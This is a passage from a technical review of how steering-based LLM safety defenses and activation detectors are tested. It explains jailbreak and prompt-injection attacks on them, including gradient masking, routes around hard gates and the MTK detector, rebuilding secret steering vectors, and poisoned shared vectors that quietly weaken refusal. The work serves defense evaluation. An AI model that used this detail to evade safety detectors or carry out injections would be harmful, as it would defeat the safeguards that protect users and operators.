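The last column can overstate the attack's success because the attacker gets one attempt per layer. If each of 31 layers gave an independent 10% chance, 96% of requests would succeed at least once. The layers aren't independent, since the same prompts tend to fail at many of them, but the repeated attempts still raise the figure. The success rate at the best single layer is a better measure, although the researchers identified that layer after seeing the results, and the rate varies with the noise. On Llama-3.1-8B, three random seeds gave 42%, 56% and 65%.

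The perturbations that Gu and colleagues describe as minor are large. A vector whose entries have the same mean and standard deviation as those of h also has the same length as h. In a space with thousands of dimensions, random noise is nearly perpendicular to any given activation, so adding it turns the activation by about 45 degrees and makes it about 1.4 times as long. Many models stop refusing under this treatment and still write something the judge labels harmful. This is informative, but it doesn't mean that a small perturbation would have the same effect.

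A second version uses a gradient to choose the direction. It computes how the activation should change to make a harmful opening more likely, keeps only the sign of each component, and adds the result in one step. On Llama-3.1-8B, this attack succeeded 82% of the time at the best layer, compared with 41% for noise.

The researchers also report that adding noise to a GCG attack raised success at any layer on Llama-3.1-8B from 14% to 93%, which they take as evidence that the two attacks combine well. But noise alone had already reached 92% on that model, so the GCG suffix seems to have added very little, although the settings may have differed.

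An earlier version of the work, *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2025), turned the successful attacks into ASABench, a benchmark of 4,862 cases in which a judge confirmed that the perturbation had changed a safe answer into an unsafe one. The researchers trained models on 60% of the cases to keep giving the safe answer under noise, and tested them on the rest. Attack success, averaged over the most vulnerable layer and its neighbors, fell from 57% to 22% on Llama-3.2-3B, but only from 35% to 28% on Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the most vulnerable layer moved from 14 to 19 after training. Training and testing used the same kind of random noise, so these results are weak evidence of how well the models would resist an attacker who follows the gradient.

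### The gap between embeddings and tokens

An embedding attack would be a better guide to ordinary jailbreaks if an attacker could turn the vectors it finds into text. Replacing each vector with the nearest real token, the obvious approach, usually fails. In the one-number example, rounding 2.4 to the token at 2 raises the loss from 0.1 to 0.9. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) reports the same problem with a single vector that deadlocks reasoning models. The nearest real tokens were too far from the vector for the attack to keep working. Akar's soft prompts, which had made Gemma answer in German, also stopped working after rounding.

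Rounding perturbed embeddings to their nearest tokens sometimes removes the attack. *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) finds that perturbations can change embeddings substantially while the nearest token at each position stays the same. Rounding those embeddings would return the original prompt.

Even if the vectors don't translate into text, a model that resists embedding attacks might also resist token attacks. Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025) tested this on 33 open models in *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*. For each of 300 harmful requests, they tried 727 prompts from six attack methods, including GCG, PAIR and handwritten templates, and counted the request as broken if any prompt worked. Trying all the prompts took an average of 1,731 seconds per request on one GPU, compared with about 5 seconds for an embedding attack.

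The tests that needed little compute predicted the results of the compute-heavy test well. The correlation was as high as 0.87 for success rates and 0.94 for model rankings. But sending each model the harmful request unchanged ranked models from different families best. Embedding attacks were more useful when the evaluator had fewer than 50 requests, because robust models almost never comply with unchanged requests, so a small sample may contain no successes.

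These correlations may not carry over to gated steering. A gate that fires on every plain harmful request would bring the success rate of plain requests close to zero, however easy the gate was to evade. Most of the models also had at most about 10 billion parameters. A correlation across many models doesn't guarantee a good prediction for a new kind of defense.

Che and colleagues compared five token attacks with six "tampering" attacks, which include changes to embeddings, activations and weights, on 65 versions of Llama-3-8B trained to unlearn hazardous biology knowledge. Representation rerouting, the training method behind circuit breakers, had lowered accuracy on the biology questions from 70% to 26%, about the same as guessing. The best token attack raised accuracy only to 28%, while the best tampering attack raised it to 66%.

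The success of embedding attacks correlated with that of the best token attack. But the researchers recommend a short round of fine-tuning as the conservative test, because it generally recovered more than the token attacks did. This fits the earlier point that the best possible embedding attack is an upper bound in theory, but the attacks found in practice are not reliable upper bounds.

### Whether such a powerful attacker matters

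Most embedding attacks require access to the model's weights, and an attacker who runs the model can usually switch the steering off. Schwinn and Geisler call embedding attacks an unrealistically strong threat for proprietary models, even though they used one to break circuit breakers. On this view, a company that serves a steered model through a chat window shouldn't worry much about these attacks, because users can enter only text.

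Che and colleagues answer with an analogy from engineering. Buildings have to withstand loads several times greater than expected, partly because nobody can foresee every load. Evaluators can't try every prompt either, so embedding attacks, which are stronger than token attacks, may reveal weaknesses that future token attacks will exploit. If a defense stops token attacks but not embedding attacks, its safety depends partly on how hard it is to search over tokens. That difficulty may be enough protection for now, but search methods are improving, as the automatically designed algorithms in *Claudini* show.

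The engineering argument is weaker if every model fails. Schwinn and Geisler's attack also succeeded 100% of the time on Llama-2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, so its result on circuit breakers shows only that the original attack was too weak, not that circuit breakers are worse than anything else. To compare defenses, an evaluator would need to record how many steps the attack takes, as the tests of obfuscated adversarial training did, or how far the vectors have to move.

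Bosco and Srinivasan, Sheng and colleagues, and Russinovich all ran GCG through their steered text models, and it mostly failed. An embedding attack on the same models would help explain why. If it broke them easily, GCG probably failed mainly because searching over tokens is hard. If it also failed, the evaluator could run the same attack on the unsteered model and then try more steps on the steered one. If the attack broke the unsteered model but not the steered one, even with more steps, that would be much better evidence for steering than another failed suffix search.

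## How thresholds, clamps and projections can hide weakness from gradient attacks

Even an embedding attack can fail against a defense that isn't robust. The attack follows the gradient, and some steering defenses contain operations that make the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the inputs that defeat the defense. This is called gradient masking. A gradient attack stalls against both masked and robust defenses, so telling them apart requires another kind of search.

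*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) identifies three causes of gradient masking in image defenses. Some defenses use operations whose gradient is missing or wrong. Some add randomness, which makes the gradient from any single run unreliable. Others repeat a computation many times, so the gradient vanishes or explodes during backpropagation.

One of those defenses replaced the brightness of each pixel with a row of zeros and ones. The developers' own attack left the classifier with 50% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues used a smooth approximation of the encoding and cut accuracy to 0% with the same limit on pixel changes, which showed that the first attack had missed images that fooled the classifier.

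Hiding a weakness protects a model only while attackers keep using a search that misses it, and the alternatives often take little effort. Athalye and colleagues argue that a defense that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than one that takes one second.

### What each operation does to the gradient

An attacker computes a gradient by working backward from the loss to the input, and each operation along the way can change that gradient. In the table, G is the gradient of the attacker's loss with respect to the edited activation h′. The last column gives the gradient that reaches h, the activation before the edit. The steering vector v has length 1, s is the detector's score, and g maps that score to a number between 0 and 1.

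| Edit | Formula | Gradient at h |
|---|---|---|
| Always-on steering | h′ = h + αv | G |
| Projection, or clamping to a fixed value c | h′ = h + (c − v·h)v | G − (v·G)v |
| Clamping to a range, component outside it | same, with c the nearest limit | G − (v·G)v |
| Hard gate, away from the threshold | h′ = h + g(s)αv, with g a step | G |
| Smooth gate | same, with g a smooth curve | G + α(v·G)g′(s)∇s |

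Adding a constant vector doesn't by itself hide weakness from gradient attacks, because it doesn't change any slope. The vector could still move the activations to a region where the loss is flat, but that can happen without steering too. AlphaSteer adds a vector that varies smoothly with the activation, so a step can't explain why the loss stayed high in its adaptive test.

A hard gate does mask gradients. The extra term in the last row contains ∇s, the direction in which the score rises, and an attacker could follow it in reverse to keep the gate from firing. With a step function, g′(s) is zero on both sides of the threshold, so the term vanishes. An attacker whose prompt triggers the gate then gets exactly the gradient of an always-on defense and spends the whole search trying to overpower the vector. The attack code runs without warning because comparing a score with a threshold is a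 valid operation that has no gradient.

Lee and colleagues chose a simple step function for CAST, though they note that a more complex function is possible. They also let developers join several conditions with "or", such as one for adult content and one for stereotypes. The attacker then has to get past several step functions, none of which has a useful gradient.

Bosco and Srinivasan's results on Falcon-Mamba look a lot like a case of weakness hidden from gradient attacks. GCG, a gradient-based attack, never got past the detector when run through the gated defense, while their smaller gradient-free search against the detector's score always did. The two tests may have used different detector settings, so the comparison is only suggestive.

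Projection deletes the part of the gradient along the direction v. If the gradient G is (3, 4) and v is (1, 0), only (0, 4) is left. The zero is correct because the edit overwrites the component along v, so changing that component at this layer has no effect. The deletion therefore usually isn't masking, though it looks similar.

Clamping to a range can mask gradients, though. Suppose a defense keeps the component along v between −1 and 2, and a prompt has a component of 5. Small changes to the component leave the clamped value at 2, so the gradient along v is zero. Lowering the component to 1 would change what the later layers receive, but the gradient doesn't show an attacker that.

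Even a formula that looks smooth can have this problem. *Steering Beyond the Support* pushes activations along the slope of a small neural network, f. If f uses ReLU, a common function made of straight-line pieces, its slope is constant within each of many small regions. The push is then constant there too, so an attacker can't use the gradient to find out how to weaken it. That would undermine the paper's strongest adaptive test, which tried to minimize the slope. Using a smooth function instead of ReLU would avoid the problem.

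Steering code can also remove gradients by accident. Developers usually write it for generating text, which needs no gradients, so it may detach intermediate results, meaning that the software treats them as constants when computing gradients. Detaching v is harmless because v doesn't depend on the prompt. Detaching the score w·h in AlphaSteer's push, (w·h)r, would hide that lowering the score weakens the push. An evaluator can catch this by changing an activation slightly and comparing the actual change in the loss with the change the gradient predicts. This check won't flag a hard gate, because the gate's true slope is also zero.

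### A hard gate and a smooth substitute

Suppose an attacker controls a single number, x, which starts at 0. The detector's score is 4 − x, and the gate fires if the score is above 2, so it stops firing once x reaches 2. Raising x also makes the jailbreak itself slightly worse. The attacker wants to minimize

L = 1 + 0.1x + 4g

where g is 1 if the gate fires and 0 otherwise. The loss starts at 5 and would be 1.2 at x = 2.

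With the hard gate, the slope of the loss is 0.1 on both sides of the threshold. Gradient descent therefore lowers x, which raises the detector's score and moves away from the solution. Now replace the step with a smooth curve:

g = 1 / (1 + e^−(s − 2))

At x = 0, the curve contributes −0.42 to the slope, for a total of −0.32, so the attacker raises x instead. The table shows three steps of each search. Each step moves x against the slope by twice the slope's size. The loss columns use the real, hard gate for both searches.

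| Step | x, hard gradient | Real loss | x, smooth gradient | Real loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5.00 | 0 | 5.00 |
| 1 | −0.20 | 4.98 | 0.64 | 5.06 |
| 2 | −0.40 | 4.96 | 1.74 | 5.17 |
| 3 | −0.60 | 4.94 | 3.51 | 1.35 |

The search with the hard gradient will never stop the gate from firing, even though its loss falls at every step. The smooth search raises the real loss twice before lowering it by almost 4. An attacker who rejected every step that raised the real loss would have given up before that drop.

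GCG is partly protected from this problem because it ranks its candidate prompts by their actual loss. If one of them keeps the gate from firing, GCG will probably select it. But getting closer to the threshold without crossing it doesn't improve a prompt's rank, so if crossing takes several swaps, GCG may never make the first of them.

### Getting a usable gradient back

The attacker's easiest remedy is to optimize the score s directly instead of the gate's thresholded output. Adding max(0, s − θ) to the loss, where θ is the threshold, gives a steady gradient with respect to the score while the gate fires. If a gate joins several conditions with "or", the attacker adds one such term for each. The attacks that defeated HiddenDetect and HSF also targeted the detectors' scores and left out the thresholds.

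Athalye and colleagues developed backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) for defenses that have no smooth score to attack. The attacker runs the real defense forward and uses a smooth approximation only to compute the gradient. The resulting gradients are slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps. Using the approximation in the forward pass too worked far less well on one of the defenses they broke and not at all on another. With a steering gate, a smooth approximation that is halfway on in the forward pass adds half the vector, which the real defense never does, so the attacker would be optimizing against a different model.

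A search that doesn't use gradients can't be misled by bad ones, but it still needs some measure of progress. An on-or-off signal is as flat as the step function, so it doesn't show whether one failed attempt came closer than another. Bosco and Srinivasan's search worked because it had access to the detector's score.

Restarts help because only some prompts trigger a hard gate. Starting from a prompt that doesn't, the attacker gets the gradient of the undefended model and only has to avoid crossing the threshold. The evaluator should count a request as broken if any attempt works. Athalye and colleagues recommend the same for combining different attacks, since an average over attacks hides the one that succeeds.

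### Whether the attack on MTK could have worked

The MTK detector is a hard case for all of these remedies. It stores the activations of 800 benign and 800 malicious prompts. At each layer, it sorts all 1,600 by their distance from the new prompt and records the average rank of the ten nearest benign ones. An isolation forest, a standard method for spotting unusual data, then checks whether the sequence of average ranks across layers looks like that of a benign prompt. A rank stays the same until two distances change order, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. The isolation forest consists of yes-or-no splits, so it has no useful gradient either.

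Zhang and colleagues attacked MTK on Llama-2-7B with three stand-in losses at nine weights each, running 1,000 rounds of GCG per setting. They report that MTK caught 85% of the attacks on average. In six of the 27 settings, the attack never jailbroke the model and MTK's detection rate was 100%. Catching failed attacks matters less, and without those six settings the average is 81%. In the setting they treat as the strongest attack, MTK caught 76%, compared with about 95% of ordinary GCG prompts.

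The loss in that strongest setting rewards activations that are close to the benign bank and far from the malicious one. At each layer, apart from a scaling factor, it is

L_evasion = mean ‖h − b‖² − mean ‖h − m‖²

where b runs over the benign examples and m over the malicious ones. Zhang and colleagues say that this approximates MTK's ranks directly. The algebra suggests otherwise. Both terms contain ‖h‖², which cancels when one expands the squares and leaves

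L_evasion = −2h·(μ_b − μ_m) + constant

Here μ_b and μ_m are the average activations of the benign and malicious banks. The gradient is the same for every h and pushes h in the direction from μ_m to μ_b. An attacker would use the same attack against a difference-of-means probe at every layer. It ignores how near h is to particular examples, which is what MTK measures.

The loss can fall without changing the rank. With one benign example at (4, 0) and two malicious ones at (0, 3) and (0, −3), the benign example is the second nearest to an activation at (0, 20). Moving the activation to (4, 20) lowers the loss by 32, but the benign example is still second. The activation would have to move to about (16, 20) to make the benign example the nearest, and a prompt made of real tokens may not be able to move it that far.

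The results fit this reading. Detection varied between 71% and 95% as the weight on this loss rose from 0.1 to 0.9, whereas we would expect it to fall steadily if the loss were a good proxy.

Small samples could also explain the missing trend. Zhang and colleagues describe a test set of 500 jailbreak prompts. But for this loss and the one that pulls activations toward the whole benign bank, 17 of the 18 detection rates equal a whole number divided by 21, after rounding, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. If each setting had 21 prompts, the gap between 76% and 95% would be four prompts, and a measured rate of 76% would be compatible with a true rate from about 55% to 89%.

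The loss that pulls toward the whole benign bank is less flawed. Expanding its squares shows that it pulls the activation toward the benign average, which is a fixed target but may not be close to any particular benign prompt. At its highest weight, this loss got most prompts past MTK but eliminated most of the compliance. So prompts can evade MTK, but how often they can do so and still get a harmful answer remains an open question.

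A better attack would use a smooth version of the rank itself. The rank of a benign example b is 1 plus the number of examples closer to the prompt than b is. An attacker can replace each yes-or-no comparison with a smooth curve:

rank ≈ 1 + Σₓ σ((D(h, b) − D(h, x)) / T)

Here x stands for each of the other examples, D is distance, σ is the same S-shaped curve that replaced the hard gate, and T controls how steep the curve is. The gradient depends mostly on examples whose distances are close to b's, where a small move could change the order. The attacker could also use MTK's real anomaly score when GCG ranks its 512 candidates, since that step needs no gradient.

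An image detector that Athalye and colleagues examined is a discouraging precedent for MTK. It used local intrinsic dimensionality, a measure computed from an input's distances to its neighbors, and its developers' own adaptive attack had failed. Athalye and colleagues optimized images against the original classifier alone until it was highly confident in the wrong label, and the detector missed them. An attacker could try the same approach on MTK by continuing to optimize after the jailbreak works, until the harmful answer is very likely. This may not work, because ranks across layers measure something different, but it would take little effort to test.

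Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks may exist, such as ones that keep activations among benign neighbors at every layer. MTK may be robust, but the 85% figure is weak evidence of robustness.

### When the attack aims at the wrong target

A gradient attack can also fail with good gradients if its objective is wrong. CounterSteer's edit, for example, is smooth. Russinovich ran GCG through the exact vector on gpt-oss-20b to test parameter manipulation, in which the agent makes a legitimate tool call but fills in a detail chosen by the attacker. The attack succeeded in 1 of 52 cases, and in that case the injection had produced the same output without any suffix. Simple rewording had succeeded in 13 of 18 cases of the same kind of attack, so the GCG result alone would overstate the defense's robustness.

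Russinovich doesn't claim white-box robustness here because the search had the wrong target. It optimized for outputs that began with the tool call, but in 306 real cases of successful parameter manipulation, the model always reasoned before making the call. The search could therefore make its target more likely without making a real compromise more likely.

A second attempt placed the target after reasoning the model had written itself. The optimizer mostly failed, and the loss stopped improving in 51 of 52 cases. The median final loss was 2.7, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 7% per token if it is a per-token average. Part of the difficulty is that changing the suffix can change the reasoning, so the search ends up optimizing for reasoning the model would no longer write. The one apparent success was a scoring error, because the model had only quoted the injection and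 called it "weird text".

The undefended model shows how weak these attacks were.

| Attack on undefended gpt-oss-20b | Injection alone | With optimized suffix |
|---|---|---|
| Calling a different tool | 26 of 52 | 22 of 52 |
| Changing a detail, first target | 38 of 52 | 28 of 52 |
| Changing a detail, target after reasoning | 34 of 52 | 29 of 52 |

The suffixes made the injections less successful in every row. Some loss is understandable because they were optimized for the defended model, but there is no sign in these results that the optimizer strengthened the injections. Running the same search directly on the undefended model would have been a useful control. If the search can't improve an injection there, its failure on the defended model is very little evidence that the defense is robust.

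Russinovich also calls the gradient tests on a second model, Qwen3-30B, inconclusive. These tests also used an immediate tool call as the target, and in 31 of 48 runs the loss was still falling when the search ended. None of the attacks succeeded, but the runs covered only 16 separate cases, so the result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 21%. The original embedding attack on circuit breakers may have had a milder version of the same flaw, since its target was a short affirmative response.

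### Signs of a stalled attack

Athalye and colleagues list several warning signs. The most useful one for steering is a gradient-free attack that beats a gradient attack. An attacker with gradients can do everything an attacker without them can, so the gradient attack should do at least as well. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) calls the opposite result a strong indication of masking, and adds that a defense that does very well against white-box attacks but only fairly well against black-box ones probably combines masking with some real improvement.

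The defense that encodes pixels as zeros and ones showed this sign when its developers combined it with adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked images. Accuracy was 80% under their white-box attack but only 67% on attacked images transferred from another model. The attack by Athalye and colleagues lowered it to 30%.

CounterSteer's parameter manipulation results show the same pattern, with rewording doing far better than GCG. The pattern also appears with the fixed refusal vector on Mistral, where handwritten role-play did much better than suffixes optimized through the vector. Neither of these edits masks gradients, so the objective and the narrow search are more likely causes. An evaluator who sees this pattern can conclude that the gradient attack is weak, but still has to find out why.

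Another warning sign is an attack that fails even with no limit on how much it can change the input. An unlimited image attack should always succeed, because it could replace the whole picture. The closest equivalent for text is an embedding attack with unbounded vectors, and the first such attack on circuit breakers mostly failed. This sign is less reliable for language models, because a heavily steered model might not have any input that produces a coherent harmful answer, whereas a classifier usually has some image for every label.

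Success should also rise when the attacker uses more steps, more candidates or a longer suffix. If it stays flat, the extra effort is probably going in a useless direction. When an attack fails, a loss that is still falling at the end means that the search was too short, while one that flattens early at a high value suggests masking or a bad objective. Random guessing shouldn't find inputs that a gradient attack missed, and an attack that takes one large step shouldn't beat one that takes many small ones.

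A defense can show none of these signs and still rely on masking. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) tested an image defense that adds random noise inside the network and had passed all five of Athalye and colleagues' checks. In one configuration, the noise raised accuracy under a standard gradient attack from 51% to 61%. When the attacker averaged the gradient over 25 random draws, accuracy fell to 45%, which is lower than the network's accuracy without noise under the standard attack. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding averaged gradients to the checklist, but warn that even this may not catch every case. A steering defense that randomized its threshold or strength would need the same test.

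## What the attacker is assumed to know

An attacker needs the model's weights to average gradients over random draws, and many attackers have only a chat window. Papers usually call these two settings white-box and black-box. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak attacks and defenses, defines white-box attackers as having the model's parameters, gradients and architecture. Black-box attackers see only its replies, though they may practice on other models. Nasr and colleagues split black-box attackers by whether they see output probabilities or only the finished output.

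These labels describe access to the model, but not what an attacker knows about a steering defense. Bosco and Srinivasan's suffix search used no gradients, as in a black-box attack, but it read the detector's score after every change, which a chat user can't do. Their padding attack needed only the ability to send text.

### Questions that replace the two labels

An evaluator can describe an attacker more precisely by answering these questions separately:

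- Does the attacker have the model's weights?
- Does the attacker know the method, including which layers and tokens the defense changes?
- Does the attacker know the vector and its strength?
- Can the attacker see the gate's score, or at least whether the gate fired?
- Does the attacker see token probabilities, only text, or no output at all?
- How many attempts does the attacker get, and what does a failed attempt cost?
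- Can the attacker change the computation, for example by switching the steering off?
- Can the attacker change the data behind the vector?

One kind of access can often substitute for another. An attacker with the weights and a description of the method can rebuild the defense and compute its scores. *Caliber* (2026), a paper on copying models through their public interfaces, notes that commercial language model services expose the probabilities of the top few tokens, and that companies serve specialized classifiers through similar interfaces. An attacker without the weights can use such scores to train a copy with far fewer queries than labels alone would require. A gate sold as a separate moderation service could leak its score through such an interface. A gate inside a chat service usually shows only a refusal, and the attacker can't be sure that the gate caused it.

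The number of attempts matters less if the attacker can practice offline. GCG tries hundreds of thousands of candidate prompts, which is easier on one's own copy of a model than through a chat account. But some attacks need few live attempts, so a limit that holds back one attacker may do little against a better one. With a budget equal to six rounds of rewriting, the attacker in *AutoDojo* succeeded 33.4% of the time against DataFilter, a defense that cleans the text an agent reads. The best of four earlier attacks succeeded 5.7% of the time with the same budget.

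The table shows which assumptions fit which deployments.

| Deployment | What the attacker has | Suitable tests |
|---|---|---|
| Chat service with private weights | Text replies, sometimes probabilities, and limited attempts | Rewording based on replies, and attacks transferred from other models |
| Chat service built on an open model | The same, plus the weights and perhaps the method | Gradient attacks through a rebuilt defense, then live attempts |
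| Agent that reads web pages or email | Control of some of that text, often without seeing the result | Either of the above, with few live attempts |
| Model that the attacker runs | Everything, including the ability to remove the steering | Tests of the model without steering |
| Service that uses someone else's vector | Control of the data behind the vector | Checks of the vector, and harmful requests sent to the steered model |

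The attacker's goal also affects which assumptions are realistic. Someone who wants a harmful answer from an open model can download it and run it without steering, so they have little reason to attack a steered copy on someone else's server unless they lack the hardware or skill. But someone who wants an agent to forward its owner's email has to attack that agent. Having the weights helps them prepare but doesn't give them access to the owner's account. The assumption that an attacker knows everything but can only send text is therefore most realistic for prompt injection.

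### CounterSteer's ladder of attacks

Russinovich tested CounterSteer, a defense from September 2026, against attackers with very different knowledge. It targets injected instructions rather than harmful requests, and its steering is always on, so these tests don't show how hard a gate would be to evade.

The attacker controls text that a tool returns but can't change the user's request, the system prompt or the list of tools. Russinovich assumes that the attacker knows the model's weights, the steering method, layers and strength, and the samples used to compute the steering vector. The strongest attack also uses the exact vector, which anyone can download with the code.

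The table gives results on gpt-oss-20b. A tool hijack makes the agent call a different tool, while parameter manipulation changes only a detail of a legitimate call.

| Attack | What it uses | Without CounterSteer | With CounterSteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of contest attacks | Nothing about CounterSteer | 128 of 2,052 | 0 of 2,052 |
| AutoDojo attacker, six rounds | Whether each attempt worked | 67.3% | 17.5% |
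| Framing search, tool hijack | The agent's output | not tested | 3 of 18 |
| Framing search, parameter manipulation | The agent's output | 18 of 18 | 13 of 18 |
| GCG on the plain model, tool hijack | Weights | 5 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| GCG through a refitted vector, tool hijack | Weights, method and fitting samples | 5 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| GCG through the exact vector, tool hijack | Everything | 22 of 52 | 2 of 52 |

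The attacks that used the most knowledge didn't succeed most often, but knowledge may still help an attacker. Someone with the exact vector can also reword an injection, so the best-informed attacker can do at least as well as the framing search. The 2 of 52 result measures only one technique that uses the vector. To measure everything an attacker with the vector could do, an evaluator would have to run every attack available at that level of knowledge on the same cases and pool the successes.

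The replay is also a weaker test than it appears, because only 128 of the 2,052 attempts worked on gpt-oss-20b without CounterSteer. The texts came from LLMail-Inject, a public contest to hijack an email assistant, and all of them had succeeded there against other models. Fewer worked on gpt-oss-20b partly because the contest's prompts warn the model about injections. CounterSteer stopped all 128, but with so few working attacks, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3%. At least 90% of the 128 used forged conversation turns or forged tool calls, which are close to what the vector was built to counter.

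The AutoDojo attacker rewrites its injections after seeing whether the agent did what the attacker wanted. Its success rate fell from 73% to 18.8% on Qwen3-30B, but only from 37.7% to 30.7% on Llama-3.1-8B. On gpt-oss-20b, the attacker still succeeded 17.5% of the time, but 14.7 percentage points of that came from the four texts it started with, so rewriting added little. Russinovich stopped the search at six rounds, and a longer one might add more.

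Attacks succeeded most often on banking tasks, at a rate of 45.8%. In these tasks, the user asks the agent to make payments listed in a document, and the successful attack adds a fake item to the bill. Because the item isn't an instruction, CounterSteer has little to suppress. Knowing what the user will ask is more useful for this attack than knowing the vector.

An attacker who knows the method also knows which tokens the defense leaves alone. CounterSteer doesn't steer text that a user pastes into a request, so an injection hidden there passes through unchanged. It doesn't steer the model's own words either. Russinovich tried injections that get the model to repeat the instruction before acting on it. When the repetition and the action came in separate turns, the attack failed even without the defense. Within a single turn, it succeeded in 3 of 24 cases without CounterSteer and none of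 24 with it, too few successes to tell whether the defense helped.

### Why rewording found more than gradients

The framing search had 24 attempts at each case. For tool hijacks, about 0.7% of individual attempts succeeded, compared with 3.8% of the suffixes that GCG optimized through the exact vector. But at that 0.7% rate, 24 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 16% of the time, which is close to the observed 3 of 18. The number of attempts can therefore explain the search's advantage on tool hijacks, although the two tests may have used different cases.

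For parameter manipulation, 30% of individual phrasings worked, so more attempts can't explain the result. The framing search had the advantage of being able to reword the whole injection, while GCG could only add a suffix. CounterSteer cut the success of injections that claimed authority, the kind its vector was derived from, by 65% to 79%, but cut the success of a plain instruction by only 34%. An attacker who tries different wordings can find this gap without knowing why it exists. GCG also optimized for the wrong target, as described earlier, whereas the framing search judged each phrasing by what the agent did.

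But the best phrasing that posed as a trusted role worked in half of the cases, as did the best bland phrasings, so bland wording isn't the whole explanation. CounterSteer evidently doesn't stop all attacks that claim authority.

The search also relied on more information than the black-box label suggests. It received only outputs as feedback, but its 24 phrasings combined the same six levels of authority and four voices that Russinovich had used to build the vector's training data. An attacker without that list would have to think of their own phrasings, and might miss some that worked or find better ones.

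### How much a secret vector protects

Keeping the vector secret protects little if the method and weights are public, because an attacker can follow the method to compute a similar vector. When Russinovich did this for gpt-oss-20b, the refitted vector had a cosine similarity of 0.974 to 0.977 with the deployed one, an angle of about 13 degrees. If an attacker could exactly cancel a refitted vector with a cosine of 0.975 and the same length, only 2.5% of the deployed vector's push along its own direction would remain. For the models that Russinovich timed, collecting activations and fitting a vector took about one to two and a half hours on one GPU node.

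Refitting can therefore substitute for knowing the vector, much as an attack on one detector can carry over to another. But the attacker had a lot of help in this test, because the refit used the same 24 samples as the deployed vector and copied two of that vector's ingredients from the released files. The main difference was that the attacker generated new answers and relabeled which injections the model had followed.

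Russinovich also fitted a vector on 36 samples, those 24 plus 12 more. Its cosine with the deployed vector was only 0.88 to 0.91, an angle of about 25 to 28 degrees. An attacker who had to collect entirely new samples might get a vector even further away. Russinovich didn't run an attack using the 36-sample vector, so it isn't clear how much a difference of this size would matter.

The GCG attack was too weak to show whether the difference between the vectors protected anything. It succeeded in 0 of 12 cases against the deployed defense, but also in 0 of 12 against the attacker's own refitted copy, where the gradients were exact. Finding no successes in 12 cases is also consistent with the exact-vector attack's 2 of 52 (3.8%), since a test of that size would find none about 62% of the time if 3.8% were the true success rate.

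No attack has yet transferred successfully, so the case against relying on secrecy rests on how close the vectors are. That closeness is enough reason for a developer who uses public weights and a published method to assume that the attacker has the vector. An attacker could try to rebuild a gate in the same way and estimate its threshold from a few live requests. CounterSteer has no gate, so its tests don't show how accurate such a copy would be.

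When the weights are private, an attacker can't compute the model's activations and has to practice on other models. Secrecy is more useful in this case, but the attacker can still reword prompts if they have some way to see which ones worked.

### Attackers who run the model

An attacker who runs an open model can leave the steering out. Developers usually add it in the code that serves the model, so removing it may mean deleting a few lines. If a developer builds a constant vector into the weights, an attacker who finds it can subtract it. Steering can therefore protect a model only when the developer controls the service that runs it.

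*Adaptive Probe-based Steering for Robust LLM Jailbreaking*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, studies attackers with nearly this much control, who can read and change activations while the model runs but can't compute gradients. They steer the model toward compliance. At a reviewer's request, the researchers tested this attack on AdaSteer, the defense whose strength varies with the prompt.

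The attack broke AdaSteer. Three automated judges rated the harmfulness of the answers from 0% to 100%, and their ratings averaged 77% on Llama-3.1-8B, 72% on Qwen2.5-7B and 58% on Gemma-2-9B. An existing steering attack did slightly better on Qwen, so breaking AdaSteer didn't always require the new method.

The researchers argue that this was to be expected because steering is essentially an adapter, a small addition to a model like those that developers often train when fine-tuning. The clamping formula given earlier, for example, is equivalent to

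h′ = (I − vvᵀ)h + cv

where I is the matrix that leaves h unchanged. This is a linear change in one direction plus a constant, and a fine-tuned adapter could do the same thing and much more. The researchers conclude that a steering defense can hardly resist steering attacks better than a defense based on fine-tuning.

This argument correctly describes what steering can do, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning will do better in practice. The same attack reached an average harmfulness score of 70% on 12 models that developers had trained to resist jailbreaks, close to its 69% average on the three AdaSteer models. On Gemma-2-9B, it scored 71% without AdaSteer and 58% with it, so AdaSteer helped a little. The most resistant of the 12 models scored 35%. Its developers had used TAR, a method that trains a model to withstand changes to its weights. This result suggests that training against the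 kind of tampering one expects helps.

An attacker with this much control could switch AdaSteer off, so they have little reason to work around it. Mishra and colleagues warn against treating a successful steering attack as evidence that prompts could do the same, and recommend that evaluators test the two separately. The AdaSteer result, for example, shows what happens when someone can edit activations, but not whether a chat user can get past the defense.

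Access to the weights can still help an attacker who can only send inputs to the deployed model. The ICML researchers also steered models that accept images toward compliance, recorded the activations, and then optimized images to produce similar activations without steering. On GLM-4.6V-Flash, the average harmfulness score rose from 28% to 92% on 200 requests not used to make the image. The models had no steering defense, and the attack could change the pixels without limit. Still, the result shows that an attacker can prepare an image on a private copy of the model and then send only that image and a request. This is a realistic threat to a service that runs an open model and accepts images.

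### Attackers who supply the vector

Some attackers need no access to the running system because they can tamper with a steering vector before anyone uses it. People share these vectors online, and llama.cpp, a popular program for running open models, can load a downloaded one with a single option. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues, June 2026) shows how an attacker could exploit this.

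In one attack, the attacker publishes a steering vector for a harmless purpose, such as making a model write in lowercase, along with a recommended strength and the example texts used to compute the vector. The attacker has replaced about 4% to 6% of the words in those texts, mostly with near-synonyms, so that the vector also points partly away from refusal. The attacker needs the model's weights to choose the replacements. Once a developer installs the vector, any user can exploit it with a plain harmful request.

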